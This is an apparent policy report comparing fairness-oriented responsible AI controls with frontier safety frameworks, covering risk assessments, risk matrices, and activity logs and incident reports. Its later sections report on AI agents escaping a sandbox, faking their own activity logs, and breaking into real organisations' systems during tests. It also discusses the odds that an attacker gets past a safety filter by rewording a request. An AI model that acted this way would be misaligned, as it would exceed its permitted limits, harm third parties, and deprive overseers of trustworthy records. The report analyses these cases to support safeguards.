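# Where Fairness-Oriented Responsible AI Controls Help or Hinder Catastrophic Risk Reduction

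## Two sets of controls and the harms they were built to prevent

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) work under two sets of controls, developed in different fields to address different harms. A *responsible AI framework* is a law, standard or company policy meant to keep AI systems fair, accountable, transparent and respectful of privacy. Most of its rules concern decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a visa. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's policy that ties dangerous capabilities of its most advanced models to required safeguards. It addresses *catastrophic risk*, the risk of mass death or comparable damage. Such damage could come from *misuse*, in which somebody deliberately uses a model to mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims that its developers and users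 did not intend and they lose control of it.

The two sets share many tools. A company may keep logs so that a rejected applicant can challenge a decision, and people investigating a cyberattack may later want the same logs. But a privacy rule may have required the company to delete them by then. Each control in the first set therefore has to be assessed separately to see whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

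### What responsible AI frameworks require

In the United States the usual reference point is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the whole organisation. For a particular system, staff then "map" the setting in which it will operate and the people it could affect, "measure" the risks, and "manage" them by deciding what to fix first. The goal is a trustworthy system, which NIST defines as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable, protective of privacy, and fair. The framework therefore already covers safety, and its account of AI risk includes improbable and systemic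 harms as well as local ones. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate.

NIST is now revising the text. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, so the American framework may lose some of its language on fairness.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI: a written policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments, assessments of a system's impact on individuals and society, internal audits, and a process for correcting faults. An outside auditor can certify that the way a company manages its AI work meets the standard, but the certification does not cover the behaviour of any individual model.

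The EU AI Act is binding law that sets duties for AI systems according to how they are used. According to the European Commission, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and sets no rules for most other systems, such as spam filters. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to *high-risk systems*, which are those with a listed sensitive use such as hiring, credit or policing. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software. Whoever sells a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, use data good enough to limit discriminatory results, document the design, give clear information to the organisation that deploys it, provide for human oversight, and reach a high level of accuracy and cybersecurity. The system must also log its activity. INNOQ's *Article Browser*, an unofficial guide to the Act, lists the data duties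 under Article 10, documentation under Article 11 and logging under Article 12.

A vendor can argue that its tool only does preparatory work and so escapes the high-risk category. The argument fails if the tool profiles people, as most CV-sorters do, and a vendor who relies on it must write down the reasoning before sale. (The wording is in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a law firm's copy of the Act from before its 2026 amendments.)

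These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement confirmed a delay to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products such as lifts and toys. Ordinary discrimination and data protection law already applies to hiring software.

A *fairness-oriented control* is a measure from one of these frameworks that protects people from discrimination, opaque decisions or misuse of their data. The label is shorthand, because the frameworks also contain duties of privacy, openness and accountability, and these duties can conflict. Testing whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, for example, usually requires knowing which applicants belong to it, and this is among the data most strictly protected by privacy law. The AI Act allows the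 use of sensitive data only under specific conditions. Its July 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for processing personal data in some kinds of bias detection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). European legislators had to adjust a privacy rule to allow fairness testing, even though the conflict involved no attacker or dangerous model.

### What frontier safety frameworks require

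METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. A month later, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine practices for leading developers ahead of an international summit. Under the first, "responsible capability scaling," a company decides in advance what risk it will not accept, commits to particular safeguards at each level of risk, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies along these lines, and four more joined later.

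Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, when the latest version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. Most of these policies center on capability thresholds, which describe things a model could do that would call for stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version METR examined, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers run *dangerous-capability tests* to find out whether a model is near a threshold, and they promise to have the matching safeguards ready before release. Nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds, and eleven covered the security of a model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. All twelve described safeguards on deployment,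 and eight gave conditions for halting development. Companies revise these policies often, so some of these details will have changed.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, sorts the safeguards into five groups. Developers can:

- keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, for instance by filtering its training data;
- train the model to refuse dangerous requests;
- run *safety classifiers*, automated systems that label prompts or responses as possibly dangerous;
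- restrict who may use which capabilities;
- give information and tools to outside defenders.

The Forum acknowledges that someone who can fine-tune a model may need only a few dozen harmful examples to undo its refusal training. Members therefore combine several safeguards and have internal and external testers try to break them.

Voluntary policies have since become law in Europe and California. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models as well as systems in use, and it imposes extra duties for any *model with systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to write, follow and update a safety framework. According to a summary by CSET,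 a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties, but warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. The general-purpose rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Europe's rules on catastrophic misuse have taken effect before its AI rules on biased hiring tools.

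California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and analysts at the California State Assembly described the successor as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the text held by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, has two parts. The first sets a scale: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The second lists what the model must have been doing:

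- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Ten thousand unfair rejections over a year cannot meet this definition, whatever their total cost, because they are neither a single incident nor on the list. The definition also excludes information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

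SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one. Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report on it at release and report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state on risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, but the clause that creates them names only the large developers. By January 2027, and every year after, a state department must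 advise on whether the definitions still fit the technology.

The two sets overlap. Two of METR's twelve companies, Cohere and NVIDIA, list unlawful discrimination among the risks their frontier policies cover. The EU Code directs developers to consider non-discrimination and privacy when they look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones. There are also many controls to sort, with more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database. Still, the main fairness-oriented controls have recognisable counterparts in the other set.

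| Fairness-oriented control | Frontier counterpart |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment: whom a system could harm, and how badly | Risk assessment against capability thresholds |
| Activity logs that let someone trace a decision | Records and reports of misuse and safety incidents |
| Data minimisation: holding only the personal data that a stated purpose needs | Monitoring of prompts and responses for misuse |
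| Equal access to a service | Trusted access: vetted users get capabilities withheld from the public |
| Open models and outside audits | Secured model weights and tests by selected outsiders |
| Explanations and public documentation | System cards (a developer's published account of a model's tests, limits and safeguards), without hazardous details |
| Bias tests | Dangerous-capability tests |
| Representative training data and filters for abusive content | Training data without hazardous knowledge, and safety classifiers |
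| Human review of decisions about people | Human power to supervise, correct and stop a model |

### A hiring tool and an attacker's assistant

CV-sorting software can mark women down if its vendor trained it on the past choices of firms that mostly hired men. Nobody intends the harm, but the vendor and the employer together cause it every day in the ordinary course of business, so evidence accumulates. An auditor with a few thousand applications can compare how often men and women get through, then repeat the comparison after a fix. The employer may well want to hide a bad result, but no one is trying to make the tool discriminate. The employer can also repair much of the damage by withdrawing the tool, reviewing the applications again and paying compensation, though some applicants will never recover their lost earnings.

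A general-purpose model could also help a would-be attacker past a difficult step in growing a pathogen. The attacker would cause the harm, against the developer's wishes, and nobody could recall the pathogen after its release. This may happen once in billions of conversations, or never, so developers have no failure rate to observe and must judge the risk from tests on related tasks.

The attacker also adapts, so a 1 per cent error rate that would be respectable in a hiring tool may be too high in a filter for dangerous requests. Suppose the filter stops 99 per cent of them. An attacker can reword the request and try again, and if each attempt is independent, the chance of getting through at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which passes one half at the 69th attempt. Banning the account after the first few alarms prevents this, provided the developer can recognise the same person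 coming back under another name. Anything the attacker learns about how the filter works improves the odds on each attempt, whereas a published bias test loses little of its value when applicants read it.

A misaligned model may itself try to defeat the controls placed on it, a problem that responsible AI frameworks written for credit scoring never had to address. SB 53 addresses it by defining critical safety incidents to include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

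The EU Code includes several of these differences in its account of systemic risk. The contributing traits it lists include harm that arrives faster than anyone can respond, harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, and harm out of proportion to the few people who cause it. These traits are matters of degree, since a faulty benefits system that cuts off tens of thousands of families can also do permanent damage. AI ethics and AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how much weight each kind of harm deserves.

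### Safety in use and safety of the model

The two sets of controls also apply to different things. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, draw the distinction from the point of view of traditional safety engineering. "Downstream" safety concerns a system in a particular use. Their example is a humanoid robot, whose hazards and controls depend on where it works. In a care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force of its grip. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone comes near. "Upstream" safety concerns the underlying model whatever its use, for instance whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

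The methods differ accordingly. A downstream engineer starts from a hazard, works back through the failures that could produce it, and adds redundancy so that no single fault can cause it. An upstream team tests what the model can do, has experts attack it, and retrains it or adds safeguards where the attacks succeed. McDermid and his co-authors see a weakness in judging risk without a context. In some traditional fields, engineers aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours or operations, while the published tests of attempts to talk models out of their safeguards showed success rates in the tens of per cent. They argue that whether those rates are alarming depends on how the model is used, which upstream frameworks barely address. But a developer that releases a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance, and attackers will not disclose theirs.

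Responsible AI frameworks mostly apply downstream, to particular uses of a model, while frontier safety frameworks mostly apply upstream, to the model itself. The AI Act's high-risk duties, for example, apply when a model ranks job applicants but not when the same model writes dialogue for a video game. Passing one kind of check is therefore weak evidence of passing the other. An employer could meet every high-risk duty with a hiring tool whose underlying model would help an attacker, and a model with excellent safeguards against bioweapons could still rank CVs unfairly. McDermid and his co-authors propose joining the two in a safety case, a structured argument with separate modules for the general-purpose model, the specific use and the wider system. Safety would be one ethical principle alongside fairness, privacy and transparency, and the people affected, or regulators on their behalf,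 would have to accept the trade-offs. The proposal is a sketch, and much of how to link the levels is still a research problem.

### What counts as help and what counts as hindrance

A fairness-oriented control helps reduce catastrophic risk if it supplies evidence, a barrier or a responsible person. Evidence is information about what a model can do or how people are using it. A barrier is something an attacker or a misaligned model has to get past. A responsible person has both the duty and the power to act on a warning.

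A control hinders catastrophic risk reduction if it informs an attacker, removes evidence, or uses up scarce resources such as expert staff, testing time before a release, and legislators' attention. Hindrance from using up resources is the hardest to demonstrate, because it requires some idea of where those resources would otherwise have gone.

The same control can both help and hinder catastrophic risk reduction, and the outcome often depends on a detail of its design. Public reporting gives regulators evidence but may also inform attackers. SB 53 addresses this by letting developers redact their published documents to protect public safety, security or trade secrets, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. In every case, a control's effect depends on what the developer would have done without it. A logging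 requirement that greatly improves a careless company's records adds nothing at a company that already keeps better logs.

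## Risk assessments and release thresholds

Responsible AI frameworks and frontier safety frameworks both require a company to work out what could go wrong with an AI system before releasing it, and to decide whether it can accept the risk that remains. The impact assessments in responsible AI frameworks start from a particular use and the people it affects, while frontier assessments start from something dangerous that a model might be able to do.

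### Assessing a hiring tool

In the CV-sorting example, the assessor first writes down the software's purpose, which might be to rank applicants for warehouse jobs so that recruiters read only the top fifth. The rest of the assessment applies only to that purpose, because a tool that ranks warehouse workers well may do badly with nurses.

Next, the assessor lists the people the tool could affect. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, suggests questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as how biased data or unfair decisions could affect the right to equal protection, and how the system could expose people to surveillance. For a hiring tool, the resulting list would include women, older workers, disabled applicants and people with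 career gaps. The assessor could also consult these people directly, as many frameworks recommend. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from Oxford, found that systematic methods for doing so are still limited or little used.

The third step is to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. An employer with past applications can measure the likelihood fairly well. Severity takes more judgement, because one rejected applicant may find another job within a week while another loses a year's earnings. Together, the two estimates give the *inherent* risk, which is the risk before anyone acts to reduce it.

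The vendor then reduces the risk. Product safety engineers prefer to change the design first, add guards second and rely on instructions last, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. For the hiring tool, the vendor would first remove a data field that stands in for sex, then ask recruiters to check the rejections, and last put a warning in the manual. The remaining risk is called the *residual* risk. Somebody has to accept it, order more work or withdraw the tool.

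### Assessing a frontier model

A frontier risk assessment starts with a threat scenario, such as criminals using a model to help them shut down part of a power grid. Analysts break the attack into steps, like getting into the network, reaching the control systems and causing lasting damage. They look for the steps where attackers currently lack the skill or time, because a model's help matters most there.

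The developer sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in industrial software without expert help, and then tests the model on related tasks. Because tests can miss some of what a model can do, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires a safety margin. According to Ziosi and her co-authors, the margin must also allow for later improvements in the model and for attackers who get around the safeguards.

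If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must put the matching safeguards in place, and senior staff decide whether those safeguards are good enough for release. The details vary by company. In the 2025 policies, Meta's thresholds led directly to "stop development," "do not release" or "release," while Anthropic's required predefined standards of security and protection against misuse.

A developer can complete all of these steps without estimating how many criminals would try such an attack, how often they would succeed, or how much damage they would do. The hiring tool's assessor had to make similar estimates at the third step.

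### The missing link from capability to harm

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) examines this gap by comparing the frontier frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards. These include general standards, one for AI and one for medical devices.

The frontier frameworks were weak on fundamentals. They mostly left their definition of risk implicit and seldom gave reasons for where thresholds were set. Most started from a fixed list of dangers, whereas the standards describe a procedure for identifying dangers. Few specified how a company would combine the results of several tests, or committed enough staff and money to do the work. Above all, they did not connect thresholds to the severity and likelihood of harm, so it was unclear whether two thresholds at the same level, one for weapons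 and one for automated AI research, represented the same amount of risk.

The standards had the opposite weakness. They define risk and require companies to justify their criteria and check whether their safeguards work, but they are abstract and predate general-purpose models, and standards bodies review them only every few years. The general standards had no explicit provision for reporting serious incidents, rarely mentioned outside testing, and lacked the quick preliminary checks that some developers use to decide which models need a fuller examination.

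Other dangerous industries state their limits as probabilities. American aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

An invented example shows what such a link would look like for AI. Suppose 20 groups a year each try once to attack a grid, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Without AI, each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 per cent. A new model raises the chance per attempt to 0.5 per cent and the yearly chance to about 9.5 per cent. If the developer has promised to keep the yearly chance below 5 per cent, its safeguards must reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.26 per cent, which means removing roughly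 three fifths of the increase caused by the model.

The calculation gives the developer a reason to choose one safeguard over another, which a capability threshold alone would not. A threshold can also miss an increase in risk. If 40 groups tried instead of 20, the yearly chance would climb back to almost 10 per cent with no change in the model's test scores or safeguards.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer first set a risk tolerance, the level of risk it promises not to exceed. The developer would then turn the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the controls. In the paper's fictional example, a model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must have a specified level of security around it to keep the chance of $500 million in economic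 damage below 1 per cent a year. Any two of tolerance, capability and strength of control determine the third. If the developer cannot reach the required level of control, it would put development on hold. Under the framework, regulators would ideally set the tolerance, as they do in aviation.

Nobody has a record of AI-assisted grid attacks from which to estimate a success rate, and Campos and his co-authors concede that current methods make such links hard to establish. They propose asking panels of experts, whose answers could easily differ by a factor of ten. This uncertainty is a fair argument for capability thresholds, because a developer can test a capability before anyone has been harmed and without pretending to know how many attackers there are. But the uncertainty remains even if the developer leaves it out of the threshold. A threshold still implies some view of how much risk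 is tolerable, and outsiders cannot examine that view unless the developer writes it down.

Many developers reduce the problem by estimating only *marginal* risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. In the grid example, this is the rise from 2 to 9.5 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline, and developers differ in whether they choose the world without the model, their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn in the 2026 review that if everyone compares each new model with the last one, the total risk can keep growing even though each step looks small.

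Capability thresholds are also poorly suited to assessing fairness, because a model's test scores do not show how an employer will use it. Each framework therefore has reason to borrow from the other.

### Putting both kinds of harm in one assessment

NIST, the American standards agency, covers both kinds of harm in one document. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the generative AI supplement to NIST's general framework, lists 12 risks. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is first and harmful bias is sixth. The risks between them include false statements, loss of privacy and environmental damage. The order is roughly alphabetical and implies no ranking. For all 12, NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences.

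A shared list is useful because a company that adopted the supplement out of concern about bias would also find advice to check periodically whether its model could assist with weapons or cyberattacks, to set minimum thresholds for approving a release, and to plan how to halt a system whose risk is unacceptable.

NIST's supplement covers only risks for which NIST saw existing evidence, and leaves out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. It does not list loss of control over a model. On biological weapons, it cites research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine, but the models studied are now more than two years old. A company that waits for evidence of a catastrophe may get that evidence too late to act on it.

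The Berkeley guide is a *profile* of the NIST framework, meaning a version adapted to one technology, and Barrett and his co-authors wrote it mainly for developers of the largest models. Where NIST asks about a system's purpose and setting, the guide has developers also list foreseeable misuses, including help with weapons. When they set their risk tolerance, they define unacceptable outcomes and leave a margin between those outcomes and the worst plausible failure. They repeat the high-priority steps at each "go/no-go" decision, including decisions to begin a major stage of development.

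The profile lists "correlated bias and discrimination", alongside weapons and loss of control, among the factors that could make harm significant, severe or catastrophic. Bias is correlated when many organisations build on the same model. Someone wrongly rejected by one employer's tool can apply elsewhere, but if every large employer uses tools built on one model, those tools may all reject the same people. Barrett and colleagues add that catastrophes often harm disadvantaged people most, so preventing catastrophes is partly a matter of fairness.

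NIST's original 2023 general framework already advised developers who face a catastrophic risk to stop work safely "until risks can be sufficiently managed." This stopping rule was voluntary and did not specify how much risk was too much.

Microsoft's 2025 frontier framework, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, combines the two kinds of assessment. Staff first look for leading indicators, which are early signs that a model may have a high-risk capability. If they find one, they test the model in more depth. Then, much as in the general assessment that responsible AI work relies on, they compare the risk before and after safeguards and consider the residual risk before deployment. Executives are responsible for the process, and employees can report policy breaches and serious incidents through company channels.

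The early check saves experts' time for the models that need it. One of the deployment criteria, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, is more doubtful. This comparison is reasonable for a hiring tool, where the employer can measure both. When the risk is a catastrophe, the model's benefits are visible but the probability of harm is a guess, so the decision may depend mostly on who makes the guess.

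### How a risk matrix can put the catastrophe last

Companies often use a matrix to compare different kinds of risk. Staff score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for severity, then multiply the two scores. The EU Code lets developers express their risk estimates as a matrix, among other formats.

Suppose a company scores two risks of the same general-purpose model for severity and likelihood. Severity runs from 1 (damage below $100,000) to 5 (above $100 million), and each point represents ten times as much damage as the last. The likelihood of harm within a year runs from 1 (below 1 per cent) to 5 (almost certain). The figures are invented, and measuring lost careers and lost lives in dollars is crude, but a common unit makes the problem easier to see.

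| | Biased ranking of job applicants | Model-assisted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | Almost certain | 0.1 per cent |
| Damage if it happens | $5 million | $200 billion |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 1 |
| Severity score | 3 | 5 (the maximum) |
| Matrix score | 15 | 5 |
| Average damage per year | About $5 million | $200 million |

The matrix scores the biased tool three times as high as the attack, although the attack does 40 times as much damage on average. A team that followed the matrix and had the budget to fix only one problem would fix the biased tool and leave the more damaging problem in place.

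The cap on severity causes part of the error, since damage of $200 million and of $200 billion both score 5. But removing the cap would not be enough, because the attack would then score 8 for severity, and 8 × 1 is still less than 15. Each point of severity stands for a tenfold increase in damage, so multiplying the scores does not give the same result as multiplying the dollar amounts. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources.

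With a separate severity threshold, a catastrophic risk doesn't have to compete with ordinary risks for priority. The company could send any plausible scenario on the scale of California's definition (over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage) to a different review. It would then hold the model's release until staff show that the scenario's yearly chance is below a limit such as 1 in 10,000. The attack in the table has a chance of 1 in 1,000, so the release would have to wait until safeguards make it ten times less likely. Meanwhile, the biased ranking would stay at the top of the ordinary list, and the team responsible for it would work on fixing it.

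The severity threshold also prevents companies from offsetting one increased risk with an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, as some traditional methods allow. Fairer hiring, for example, cannot make up for a model that is more useful to terrorists. The 2026 review leaves open whether a single unacceptable risk should be enough to reject a whole model. The case for this seems strong when the risk is irreversible mass harm, because no improvement elsewhere could compensate the victims.

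This approach has drawbacks. People can imagine almost any capable model causing a catastrophe, so the review needs some test of plausibility. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existed before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The "measurable" condition is worrying because it could exclude a danger that nobody has a good test for yet. The threshold guarantees that somebody examines the 1-in-1,000 estimate, but the estimate may still be badly wrong.

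Fairness could also suffer if managers conclude that only catastrophic risks can stop a release and treat discrimination as negotiable. The Berkeley profile avoids this by applying its unacceptable-risk thresholds to significant and severe outcomes as well as catastrophic ones. A company could likewise refuse to release a hiring tool that discriminates unlawfully, whatever its score on the risk matrix.

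### The danger of a paper exercise

A sceptic will object that risk assessments don't stop releases, because staff fill in the template with scores that permit a launch that is already scheduled. On this view, broader assessments make this easier, because nobody involved understands every risk they cover, from copyright to nerve gas.

The objection has some merit. Campos and his co-authors, who favour more risk management, warn that without regular independent checks the process can become "purely performative." In the 2025 comparison, several developers required senior staff to review their evaluations, but the frameworks rarely explained what information those staff would see or how they would compare it with the thresholds. The 2026 review adds that many "external" assessments are hybrids, in which the developer picks and pays the assessor and may be able to veto publication. Researchers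 have also suggested that companies may largely lack formal rules for using new models internally, which is often how a powerful model is first used.

Even so, an assessment, unlike a general commitment to safety, can make a particular person responsible and give that person a point at which to refuse. Campos and colleagues propose that each risk have a *risk owner*, a named person who answers for it, and that a register record the risk's level before and after safeguards. Management would follow go/no-go rules written in advance. A separate chief risk officer would challenge management's decisions without owning any of the risks, and independent auditors would check the whole process. If a model then helped someone attack a power grid, investigators could find out who had accepted the risk and on what evidence.

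In the last week before a launch, commercial pressure on an assessment is greatest and the fewest remedies are available. Campos and his co-authors therefore want most of the work done before the final training run, when a company can still strengthen its security or change its plans at lower cost. For catastrophic risk, this is better than a general assessment that begins only when there is a product to describe, because a stolen or uncontrolled model can do harm before release.

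These arguments concern how assessments should work. The 2025 comparison covered written policies, not companies' decisions under them, so it cannot show whether an assessment has ever kept a dangerous model off the market. A company that writes its own thresholds can rewrite them when a model approaches them. The Berkeley team accepts that voluntary guidance is not enough, and argues in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* that standards for these models, including criteria for unacceptable risk, should be mandatory and that regulators need the authority and money to enforce them.

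## Activity logs and incident reports

To check whether a risk assessment was accurate, a company needs records of what its system did after the assessment. A log that lets a rejected applicant challenge a decision may lack the information an investigator needs after a cyberattack, or after a model has escaped its developer's control.

### What an accountability log contains

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people notice when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and help the vendor and the organisation using it monitor how it works. Article 12 prescribes particular entries only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what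 input produced a match, and who checked the result.

A vendor of CV-sorting software can therefore choose most of what its log records. A sensible log would include the time, the software version, a reference number for the application, the score, and whether a recruiter overruled it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, also recommends tracking which version of the training data went into each model. If women's scores drop, an auditor can then tell whether the software or the applicants changed.

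*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures come from how people and systems divide the work, for instance when nobody is sure who should check what. An activity log can miss these failures. It may show that a recruiter approved 400 rejections without showing whether the recruiter read any of them, although approvals two seconds apart would strongly suggest the recruiter had not.

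The vendor must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. The public has no right to read these logs. The vendor and the employer read their own, and a national authority can demand access if it gives reasons. A rejected applicant has to seek access through data protection law, the authority or a court.

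### What catastrophic-risk work needs in addition

A hiring log is organised around decisions, but an attacker may spread the work across several exchanges so that none looks suspicious alone. Someone preparing to attack a water company might use one account to ask about industrial control software, a second to write a network scanner and a third to fix a bug in it. To connect the accounts, the developer has to know that they share a payment card or a way of working. The developer must therefore hold more information about customers than an accountability log requires, which reduces their privacy.

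Developers also need records of what *agents* do. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, opening web pages and using other software. Its final answer may be one line long, and developers need the record of its *tool calls* (the instructions it sent to other software) to tell whether it got that answer by reading a file or by breaking into a server.

Article 12 covers systems in listed sensitive uses, which do not include most of a developer's own work with its newest models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that developers may run those models internally with fewer safeguards than customers get. Catastrophic-risk work needs logs of this internal use too.

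Finally, the logs need protection from the agent. An agent with access to the right server can edit its own log, which a CV-sorter can't do, although the employer using the CV-sorter may want to delete an embarrassing record. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that agents in a 2026 security breach at OpenAI faked parts of their own activity logs. One defence is to send every entry immediately to a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. Another is to store each entry with a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the fingerprint before it, so that if any entry is later changed, the fingerprints no longer match. A hash cannot show that an entry was false from the start, so the software that writes the log also has to run outside the agent's control.

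### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, about 1 in 23,500, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected in total.

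All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup, so the prompts included the false statement that Claude had no internet access.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that the target was real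 and stopped.

Without the stored runs, probably nobody would have connected these break-ins to Anthropic. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but an upload from a disposable email address does not show that a model was responsible.

Anthropic also used the records to correct its first explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because the models' *reasoning traces*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, described the internet as part of a simulation. Researchers later edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the run from particular points. The model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.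 In its later assessment, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims from the model's own account. The experiment required the full text of the run, so the times, versions and scores in a typical hiring log would not have been enough.

Anthropic kept its test transcripts but had generally reviewed only a sample of them after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The July search overlooked some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026. A developer that deleted its logs after six months, the European minimum for high-risk systems, would have deleted the record of the January run before anyone looked for it.

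Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another case of similar severity. That result is reassuring, although it depends on one Claude model's review of the work of others. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

The two kinds of logging therefore share basic infrastructure. Both need accurate clocks, version numbers, secure storage and staff who can search an archive, and a company that has built these for a hiring product can reuse them for agents. But Article 12 would not have required any of the records behind Anthropic's findings, because a hacking exercise is not a listed sensitive use. The six-month minimum was too short, and an ordinary accountability log would have recorded too little. The privacy objection to long retention is weak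 here. These tests ran on separate systems with no access to customer data, so a developer can keep the records for years without storing anyone's conversations.

### What counts as an incident, and how soon to report it

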